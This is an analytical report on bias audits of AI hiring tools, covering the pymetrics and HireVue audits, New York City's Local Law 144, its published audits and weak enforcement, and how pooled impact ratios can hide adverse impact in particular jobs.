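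The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor can ask for more or interview staff. Under BABL's New York criteria, the company runs the bias tests and the auditor checks its work. This is efficient when a company has many tools and its own testing team, but Lam and colleagues acknowledge that having the auditor run the tests may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping.

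The auditor also needs to know which applicants the company analysed, why they are suitable for the analysis and how recent their records are. The company must explain how it learned applicants' race and sex, and report how many applicants have no known race or sex. BABL's criteria let a company infer these labels if it justifies the method and its calculations account for likely errors in the labels, but New York does not accept inferred labels.

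The criteria for the calculation require more than New York's rules. The company must show the uncertainty in each impact ratio and explain any ratio below 0.8. If the tool selects people instead of scoring them, the company must also test whether the gaps are statistically significant.

Two further sets of criteria concern management. The company needs someone in charge of addressing bias who can influence changes to the product, and it must have assessed the tool's risks within the past year. That assessment can affect what the auditor measures. If recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, for example, an auditor who counted everyone on the list as "selected" would miss any bias in who appears on that page.

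Next, the auditor verifies the evidence, for instance by reading message logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. The company can correct factual errors in the draft report, but the published version must state whether the company met each criterion and whether it passed overall. The tool then gets a certificate recording the outcome. The procedure has no separate stage for fixing problems.

Readers may also struggle to tell what passing an audit means. Financial auditors choose among four standard opinions with agreed meanings, but AI auditors have no widely accepted equivalent.

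### Inside pymetrics' code

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe a "cooperative audit" of pymetrics' game-based screening. They think it may be the first publicly documented fairness audit in which a company willingly worked with outside investigators. A team from Northeastern University examined the screening in summer 2020, under a contract signed that March.

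The audit tested pymetrics' claim that it released only models that satisfied the four-fifths rule. The company checked each model before release on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their race and sex. The auditors set out to answer five questions:

| Question | What the auditors did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
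| Do the models use race or sex as inputs? | Read the code and examined the training data | No, only the bias tests use them |
| Could a client trick pymetrics into releasing a biased model? | Manipulated the data that a client supplies | None of their attempts worked |
| Could pymetrics' own staff release one? | Examined the review process | The software would allow it, but a second data scientist reviews each model |
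| Do assumptions about the data distort the bias test? | Tried other ways of filling in missing game results | The results barely changed |

For the third question, the auditors considered what a dishonest client might do, such as having one employee play the games 50 times and inventing performance records for 50 people. When they fed manipulated data into the code, it either produced no model that passed or removed the bias.

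Pymetrics' safeguard against its own staff was weaker because it relied on people. The data scientist who built a model had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a colleague reviewed it. The company's systems did not repeat the bias test before a model went live, so two careless or dishonest employees could have released a biased model.

When a player had skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. The auditors found that some groups had more gaps than others and that groups often played differently, so the median might misrepresent some groups. They refilled the gaps in the bias group's data with more accurate methods and retested one model, which still satisfied the four-fifths rule for cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. This is reassuring for pymetrics' usual cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles, but less so for an employer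 who interviews only the top 10%.

The auditors spent a day with pymetrics staff and received eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One was a blank template, and seven came from completed client projects. Pymetrics picked five of those at random from the previous six months and included another because the client wanted extensive changes to the bias test. The seventh came with its full data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They worked on a virtual computer that pymetrics provided, so the company kept control of the code and data. Afterwards they watched an employee build and release a model, to check that the notebooks matched what the company did in practice.

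The auditors and Pymetrics had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule, the choice of groups or the decision to test for bias after training. They also agreed not to examine combinations of race and sex, although New York now requires this. Pymetrics had been interested in these combinations, but all parties accepted the legal argument that a company might be sued if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard regulators did not recognise.

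Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings. They had considered working for free, but worried that this would exploit the graduate students involved and set a precedent that few other auditors could afford to follow.

The contract let the auditors publish unfavourable results if they first gave pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. They kept their test methods secret from the company and had the final say over what they wrote. Wilson explains in *Algorithm Audits* that they also put the contract and budget online. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the auditors alone wrote the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. Its public version omits the section on how pymetrics trains its models, at the company's request.

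The auditors said they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed this audit". They said the verdict assumed that pymetrics had given them genuine code and data, and that it covered only the standard process in summer 2020, not versions customised for clients or the company's yearly checks on real applicants. As computer scientists, they also felt unqualified to judge whether the games measured anything that mattered in a job.

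The auditors also could not establish whether the bias group resembled real applicants. Pymetrics told them that over 75% of players stated their race and sex, but Bommasani and colleagues later found no record of race for almost 60% of applicants. Although the two figures may cover different people, the discrepancy shows why an auditor should check such claims against the data.

The pymetrics audit gave good evidence that the code worked as the company said. It could not show that every released model would treat real applicants equally, and researchers later found adverse impact in some jobs.

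Lam and colleagues cite the audit as an example of one without safeguards against conflicts of interest, which seems unfair given how much the auditors did to limit such conflicts. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, presents it as accountability done well, but notes that the auditors reached their judgement without debating it with the company and could sanction it only by publishing the results.

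### HireVue and the meaning of "representative"

HireVue sells software that scores recorded interviews and games. In April and May 2020, the consultancy ORCAA, led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audited the company's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software scored applicants on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability, and ranked them. Those at the top went on to an interview, those at the bottom were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

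*Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) reports that ORCAA audited HireVue's assessments mainly through conversations. ORCAA asked HireVue staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the assessments could fail and how that would affect them. It arranged their concerns in a grid called an "ethical matrix" and discussed with HireVue which were the most serious. It then reviewed HireVue's documents on testing, and ORCAA and HireVue drew up a list of remedies together.

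This method uncovered a problem that could be easy to miss in a table of selection rates. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, for example because the candidate was inaudible or said very little. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", so the software set their videos aside more often. HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and began scoring them automatically, which closed the gap. But ORCAA does not report whether these candidates did better or worse as a result.

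ORCAA concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It had accepted HireVue's word that the company was carrying out the remedies. Alex Engler points out in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021) that ORCAA had not independently analysed HireVue's data or tested its models. He thinks that under clear standards, the work might count as a case study or review instead of an audit.

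The dispute was about how HireVue described this result. In its press release, HireVue (2021) said ORCAA had audited "a representative use case". ORCAA's report says the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, because ORCAA had encouraged the company to choose a challenging one. It also says the audit did not cover assessments HireVue customised for clients.

Engler accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit and of putting the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. HireVue had quoted the main conclusion accurately, and a challenging case may be more informative than a typical one. But customers who read only the press release could reasonably have believed that the conclusion applied to products ORCAA never examined.

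HireVue also decided to stop analysing candidates' faces around the time of the audit, and headlines such as Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) may have suggested a connection. HireVue says it made the decision independently, and ORCAA's report confirms that the change had begun before the audit.

Companies can overstate an audit's result without misquoting it. In a summary for applicants, Harver says BABL AI found that pymetrics' assessments "meet the required standards for fairness". This probably refers to a New York City audit, in which case there was no such standard to meet, because the city sets no minimum impact ratio.

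### Who pays the auditor, and who is qualified?

Engler notes that the more thorough audit came from academics with other sources of income, while ORCAA depended on its clients. Two cases are too few to show that money explains the difference, but an auditor that depends on its clients has a clear incentive to please them. Lam and colleagues, whose own employer competes for this work, say little stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass. Companies can look for a lenient auditor, a practice known in finance as "opinion shopping", so an auditor that adopts stricter rules than the law requires may lose business.

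Engler proposes that auditors be paid before they deliver their results and have no other financial relationship with the company. He also wants them to examine enough models to represent the whole range, keep their methods secret and generally not assume good faith. The pymetrics audit met some of these conditions, but the auditors assumed good faith and let the company draw the random sample. HireVue announced that it would continue to work with ORCAA on improving its products, which would break Engler's rule against other financial ties if ORCAA charged for the work.

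Paying auditors in advance removes the risk that a client will withhold the fee after a bad result, but auditors may still hope to be hired again. Letting a regulator choose the auditor would address that more directly. Lam and colleagues list this option, along with making auditors liable for false assurance. Engler points out that financial auditors must meet professional standards and risk lawsuits and damage to their reputation if they miss a fraud, but little of this applies to people who audit algorithms.

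Anyone who meets New York's independence rules can audit a hiring tool there, because the city does not require a qualification. By 2024, auditors could take courses from the engineering association IEEE, the non-profit ForHumanity and BABL's own training business. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how organisations manage AI, but it does not set out a procedure for auditing hiring tools. Lam and colleagues found that no set of audit criteria had been widely adopted and that auditors learned mostly on the job. In late 2025, Kun was still suggesting that the AI industry create an independent testing body like the one that checks whether networking equipment from different companies works together.

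### Following candidates through every stage

The pymetrics and HireVue audits focused on a vendor's software. Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona Activa, published in August 2026, also covers the people who use the software. An EU research project supported the work, so it did not depend on a fee from the vendor.

Galdón-Clavell divided the agency's process into seven stages, from the employer's vacancy through the analyst's search on TalentClue to the employer's choice of whom to hire. For each stage, she identified what could go wrong and whether the agency could see it. She then compared the candidates with Barcelona's workforce and calculated how often different groups reached the shortlist between September 2017 and September 2022.

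The overall figures looked fair. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But women did worse when the job was full-time or better paid:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
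| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The process matched women's profiles with lower-paid vacancies than men's in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched with a vacancy but only 14.6% of those shortlisted.

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit like New York's would have looked only at the overall figures and found nothing wrong. This criticism is slightly unfair, because a New York audit counts the applicants a tool moves forward, not the ones employers hire. But it still wouldn't have separated full-time from part-time jobs.

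Some of her results could have innocent explanations. She had no data on candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of the records did not state the candidate's sex. The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The process may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records while preparing the data. Even the reassuring figure for hires is uncertain, because the agency did not systematically record what happened after it sent employers a shortlist.

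The shortlisting gap narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but this is also hard to interpret because the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%, and a lower rate tends to shrink the gap in percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. Had it stayed at 0.69, the gap would have fallen only to about 3.3 points, so women's relative chances did improve. The audit can't establish why, and an auditor who saw only one of those years would have reached a very different conclusion from one who saw only the other.

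TalentClue kept its matching logic and any fairness tests secret from both the auditor and the agency, so Galdón-Clavell could not separate the platform's influence from the analysts'. She recommends that public agencies make access to this information a condition of buying the software, since a vendor has less reason to cooperate once it has the contract. The agency could fill other gaps itself, for example by recording analysts' search terms and their reasons for rejecting people.

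### When several companies supply the parts

Barcelona Activa relied on one outside platform, but an employer may use a job site, a résumé parser and a ranking program from three different companies. Sharma and Molamohammadi examined this problem in April 2026 by reviewing research and law. They did not test a real system.

Suppose a parser often fails to read the dates on résumés from people who worked abroad. The parser doesn't select anyone, so it has no selection rate to audit. The ranking program may pass an audit that uses accurate data. But when it ranks applicants using the parser's output, it could treat experienced immigrants as if they had never worked, and the employer's cut-off would reject them.

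Small gaps can also compound across stages. If each of three screening stages lets through one group at 0.9 times the rate of another, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

To test the whole process, an auditor would need something from every company involved:

| Company | What it controls | What the auditor needs from it |
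|---|---|---|
| Parser vendor | How the software turns a résumé into data | Original résumés and the data extracted from them |
| Ranking vendor | The model and its updates | Scores, and a record of which version produced them |
| Job platform | Applicants' data and who appears in searches | Data on the people it filtered out |
| Employer | Settings, cut-offs and final decisions | A log of settings, overrides and hires |

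New York makes the employer responsible for the audit, but Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that vendors can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Platforms do not have to share the applicant data either. The law requires an audit of "the tool" but does not make clear where a tool made of several programs begins and ends, so an employer can commission an audit of one part and leave the rest untested.

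An auditor who finds a gap may not be able to say who should fix it. The employer is legally responsible but can't change the vendor's model, and the vendor can't change the employer's settings. Sharma and Molamohammadi therefore want contracts to specify who will fix each kind of problem, how quickly and at whose expense.

They also recommend an audit at least every quarter and after any vendor update. More frequent audits would catch changes sooner, but each would cover fewer applicants, so its impact ratios would be less reliable. A cheaper precaution would be to run the same test résumés through the whole system after every update and investigate any change in which ones pass.

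## What have New York's published audits shown, and is the law enforced?

New York City keeps no register of the audits that Local Law 144 requires, so anyone who wants to study them has to search employers' websites one at a time. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Many reports covered several tools or jobs, and the researchers counted each combination as a separate audit, for a total of 116.

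Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit. More than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report, but the law may not cover much of that software, so the gap doesn't prove that companies are breaking the law.

Published audits don't always stay available. Some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy. Audits are supposed to be yearly, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the audits they replaced.

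### What the results look like

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A full audit makes about twenty comparisons, and some of the groups are tiny, so this doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

Gerchick and colleagues treated each audit's results for sex, race, and their combinations as separate sets, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of the sets. In 41% of those, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern, which is roughly what one would expect if small samples caused many of the low ratios.

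Some auditors also calculated the ratio differently from the city. The city's formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. Dividing by a lower rate raises every ratio. If three groups have rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the lowest group's ratio should be 0.75, but an auditor who divides by 50% would report 0.90.

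Basic facts were often missing too. In 86% of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. In 62% they couldn't tell which jobs the tool was for, and in a few they couldn't identify the auditor.

### Invented applicants and repeated results

About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, 75% used historical data, and 9% were unclear about which they used.

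In at least one case, the scores in the test data came from a random number generator. Such an audit contains no information about the tool, and with enough invented applicants it would show a good result however biased the real software was. Another audit, of an image-analysis tool made by the testing company HackerRank, used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. The city sets no standard for test data, so this is probably legal.

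Gerchick and colleagues found a different problem with historical data. Identical results sometimes appear more than once without explanation, which they call "silent duplicates". Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying analyses. All four companies used HireVue's software, which DCI Consulting Group had audited for each of them.

This may well be legal, since employers can rely on an audit that pools several companies' records. But an applicant who reads JetBlue's audit would naturally assume it describes JetBlue's applicants, and she usually can't find out how many of them it includes. Because some of the 116 audits are duplicates, they aren't all independent evidence, so the 53% figure is less precise than it looks.

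Some companies nevertheless drew confident conclusions. In the public version of its audit, one vendor wrote that the audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but that version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI said that an Eightfold matching tool had passed its criteria, although the audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of the people the tool had assessed. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL audit that recorded a failure. That could mean the criteria are easy to meet, or that clients who fail don't publish.

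### How much the missing people could matter

Missing data is the most common weakness. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and several audits excluded far more people than they included.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results. Suppose a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x other people didn't state their group. If all x of them belonged to this group, its selection rate would be somewhere in this range:

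s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

The lower end is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the missing people, and the upper end is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing both by the highest group's selection rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

The calculation for the résumé screener in the city's rules leaves out 250 people whose group is unknown. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 51.7% of White applicants, so the published ratio would be 0.84. If all 250 people were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out of 640 and their ratio would be 0.51. If the tool selected all 250, the rate would be 420 out of 640 and the ratio would be 1.27. White applicants would then have the lower selection rate, at 0.79 times the rate for Black applicants.

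It is very unlikely that everyone who left the question blank belongs to one group, so the researchers also tried a milder assumption, that they divide among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else. Black applicants are about 15% of the people in the example, so about 38 of the 250 would be Black.

| What the auditor assumes about the 250 people | Selection rate for Black applicants | Impact ratio |
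|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out, as the city's method does | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| All are Black | 26.6% to 65.6% | 0.51 to 1.27 |
| 38 are Black | 39.7% to 48.6% | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| Any number are Black, but the tool selected exactly 120 of the 250 | 32.7% to 56.9% | 0.63 to 1.10 |

Among the published ratios for which the researchers could do this calculation, 70% had a lower bound under 0.8 on the extreme assumption and 28% on the milder one. Neither figure estimates how many tools fail the four-fifths rule, because even the milder assumption allows for the tool having rejected every missing member of the group, which would be strange if it selected about half of everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues used the extreme assumption in the main part of their paper because it assumes the least, and because earlier research suggests that people who withhold their race are not a typical sample of applicants.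 The 28% seems more useful as a rough guide to how many results are fragile.

The last row of the table shows how an auditor could narrow the range without asking anyone's race. A vendor normally knows what its tool decided about the 250 people, even if it doesn't know their race. If the tool selected 120 of them, the worst case for Black applicants is that all 130 people it rejected were Black and none of the 120 it selected were. If the other groups' rates stay fixed, the range shrinks to between 0.63 and 1.10. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate for people whose group is unknown, which New York doesn't require.

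### The employers who publish nothing

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) studied how many employers publish an audit. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as a job applicant might. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on an employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, looking for an audit report and the notice that tells applicants about the tool.

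| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Some of the 18 reports were copies of one another, which left 13 different ones.

*Null Compliance* sampled mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so its results provide little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It also added employers from a pilot search for published audits to the list from which it drew the sample. The share of similar employers that publish an audit was therefore probably lower than the 5% it found.

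The researchers say that nobody outside the companies can know whether the 95% of employers for which they found no audit were breaking the law. They call it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the law required one. The employer may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that the tool's score doesn't count for enough for the law to apply. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and then hidden it in an obscure part of its website, or decided not to post it.

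The researchers surveyed the employers. Of the 26 that completed the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two others supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. It is unclear whether that helped applicants, because nobody audits the recruiters who replaced the software.

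Employers have a reason not to publish their audits, because a rejected applicant can use a ratio below 0.8 in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues think some lawyers may advise clients that not publishing is less risky. They know of one employer that took down an audit with low ratios for two groups, though the employer might have stopped using the tool.

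### Why 96% and 53% are compatible

The results in the 13 reports looked very good. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios, of which nine were below 0.8. They report that 96% were above 0.8, but their counts give 98%. Gerchick and colleagues, by contrast, found a ratio below 0.8 in more than half of the audits they collected.

The two findings mostly measure different things. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio. If 4% of ratios are below 0.8 and are scattered randomly, an audit with twenty ratios has a 56% chance of containing at least one. If the share is nine in 386, the chance is 38%. Low ratios probably cluster in certain audits, which would make both chances smaller. The samples also differ, since Gerchick and colleagues had another year of audits to draw on.

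Nearly all ratios pass, but most audits contain at least one failure, so vendors and critics can both cite the results accurately. Neither sample can show how biased the tools in use are, because employers decide which audits the public sees. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many, and perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

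### What auditors say about the law

For the companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, most of whom offered audits or related services. Most interviewees liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly.

Their main complaint was that employers can decide for themselves whether the law applies. Interviewees who had followed the drafting blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the law's narrow definition of a hiring tool. Several auditors said clients first wanted to know whether an audit was worth paying for.

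Auditors also had difficulty getting data from vendors, and some encountered confidentiality agreements between the vendor and the employer. One auditor described the vendor as the only real adversary in the process.

The interviews also reveal ways to get a good result that readers of the published table could not detect. One auditor said the city gives almost no guidance on which records to include, so a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another said some clients shared little data at first but gave full access once the early results looked bad. If clients supply more data only after a bad first result, some results that were bad by chance will improve, while those that were good by chance won't be rechecked.

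Auditors said that colleagues still guess applicants' race and sex from their names, although the city forbids it. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the population is. If someone labels applicants male or female at random, the two groups will appear to do about equally well even if the tool favors one sex.

The interviewees disagreed about who counts as an auditor. Some thought an auditor should only deliver a verdict, as financial auditors do, while others also advised clients on how to fix problems and thought this made their audits better. In some early cases, a different department of the same company did the audit and called itself independent. The city's rules don't allow this if the department's staff work for the employer.

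Auditors have an interest in a stronger law, which would bring them more work, and these interviews date from the law's first six months. But the specific practices they describe reflect poorly on their own industry, which makes those parts more believable. Several also said that the law had led clients to document their software and discuss its risks for the first time, and one described it as a bad but necessary first attempt.

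### The Comptroller's audit of the city

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published their study in June 2025. That December, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of enforcement by the city between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

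The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line. 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt (2026) report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department had received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

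Even with a working telephone line, few applicants would have much to report. An applicant who receives no notice usually doesn't know that software scored her, let alone how much weight the recruiter gave the score.

The department had also examined 32 companies that had published audits, and it found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Because these are only possible violations and one company could account for several, the figure doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law. But the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. The department hadn't used its official workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could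 have done both.

All 32 companies the department reviewed came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The department therefore checked only companies that had at least tried to comply, and it could not learn anything from the review about employers that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence is a weak defense, because a department that doesn't look for violations won't find much evidence of them. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office, check that companies renew their audits each year, and sometimes interview employers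 or ask for a demonstration of the tool.

However, the department declined to research why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to investigating all the possible violations the Comptroller found, though it said it might look at some. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it.

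Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, the firm whose HireVue audits contained the repeated results. DCI and DLA Piper both sell help with complying, so they have a commercial reason to tell employers that stricter enforcement is coming. The promises the department turned down suggest that employers who publish a poor audit have more to worry about than those who publish none.

### What has happened in 2026

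The department has since become more aggressive in general. In a November warning to clients, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale describes the first ten months of a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The firm expects tougher and more sophisticated enforcement, with more money and staff. It is less clear whether this has reached hiring tools. The Washington Legal Foundation's August list of three recent developments in the regulation of AI at work (2026) still had the Comptroller's audit from the previous December as its New York entry.

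New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithms affect employees. On October 5, the council held a hearing on a package of AI bills, which the city called the first of its kind in the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce objected to the bills' broad definitions of terms such as "AI model", "chatbot" and "AI advertisement", and to provisions that would let private citizens sue, according to Tomkowitz's *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (2026). Those terms suggest that the council was mainly concerned with uses of AI other than hiring. But a right to sue would matter a good deal for hiring tools, because under Local Law 144 an applicant who suspects that an audit is missing can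 do little except call the city.

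## Can a tool pass overall and still disadvantage a group in particular jobs?

Suppose an employer uses the same tool to screen applicants for two jobs. For job X, it selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. For job Y, the figures are reversed.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job Y | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
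| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and chance would rarely produce gaps this large (z is 2.8 for each). But an auditor who pools the jobs gets a selection-rate ratio of 1, which would mislead group B applicants for job X.

Pooling jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose the tool selects 60% of both groups for job X and 20% of both for job Y. If 80 of group A's 100 applicants apply for job X and 20 for job Y, and group B's numbers are the reverse, the tool selects 52 people from group A and 28 from group B. The pooled ratio of selection rates is 0.54, although the tool selects both groups at the same rate in each job. Pooling departments produced the same kind of gap in Berkeley's graduate admissions.

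New York lets auditors pool data from different jobs and even different employers. How much disadvantage this can hide in particular jobs depends on how much a tool's results vary from job to job in practice.

### What pymetrics' pooled figures hid

Bommasani and colleagues could measure that variation because they had 4,197,168 applications that pymetrics had screened for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The pooled impact ratios were therefore 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.90 for Black applicants, both well above 0.8.

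The researchers then calculated the ratios for each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

With hundreds of positions to test, some gaps would look significant by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This starts from each gap's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

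p-value ≤ 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the gaps from smallest p-value to largest and finds the last one whose p-value is below the threshold for its rank. That gap and all those ranked before it count as significant. With 772 tests, the threshold is about 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and 0.0065 for the hundredth smallest. The Bonferroni correction would apply the 0.00006 threshold to every gap. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts some false positives, but limits them to an expected 5% of the gaps it flags.

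| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications to those positions | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Some summaries confuse the last two columns. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* both report that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but the 26% figure is the share of applications.

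Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would show adverse impact on Black applicants and 8.5% would show it on Asian applicants. The researchers think these figures may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others.

If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants.

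In an interview for Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, compares the result to a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs. But the table suggests that complete reversals were rare, since only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants. Dilution probably explains more of the result, because three-quarters of Black applicants' applications went to positions outside the 82, where they seem to have done about as well as White applicants overall. Closing the gaps in the 82 positions would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the rate for White applicants.

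Averaging the ratios by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but eight of the 48 positions had adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering jobs had averages below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants, and the researchers could test at most ten of those positions for either group.

Adverse impact was much less common by sex alone, occurring against women in 17 positions and against men in one. When the researchers combined race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. These shares are higher partly because each group is compared with the best-performing one, which is likely to have a higher rate when there are more groups.

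### The New York audits of the same tool

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers applications from 2022, the last year of the researchers' data. Pymetrics did the calculations and combined the results for all the models used by employers with a presence in New York City. The ratios were 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and the overall verdict was "PASS". An applicant could not have learned from these combined results how her group had done in the job she wanted.

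The published tables are also inconsistent. One lists 197,821 men, but the table that combines race and sex lists 237,416, so someone probably swapped the labels for men and women.

By the July 2025 audit, which covers applications from 2024, Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the main racial groups, at 59.0%, according to pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*. The models may well have improved, but the mix of jobs may also have changed. Pymetrics also didn't know the race of 67% of applicants. Since these figures are also pooled, readers can't tell whether the gaps in particular positions have closed.

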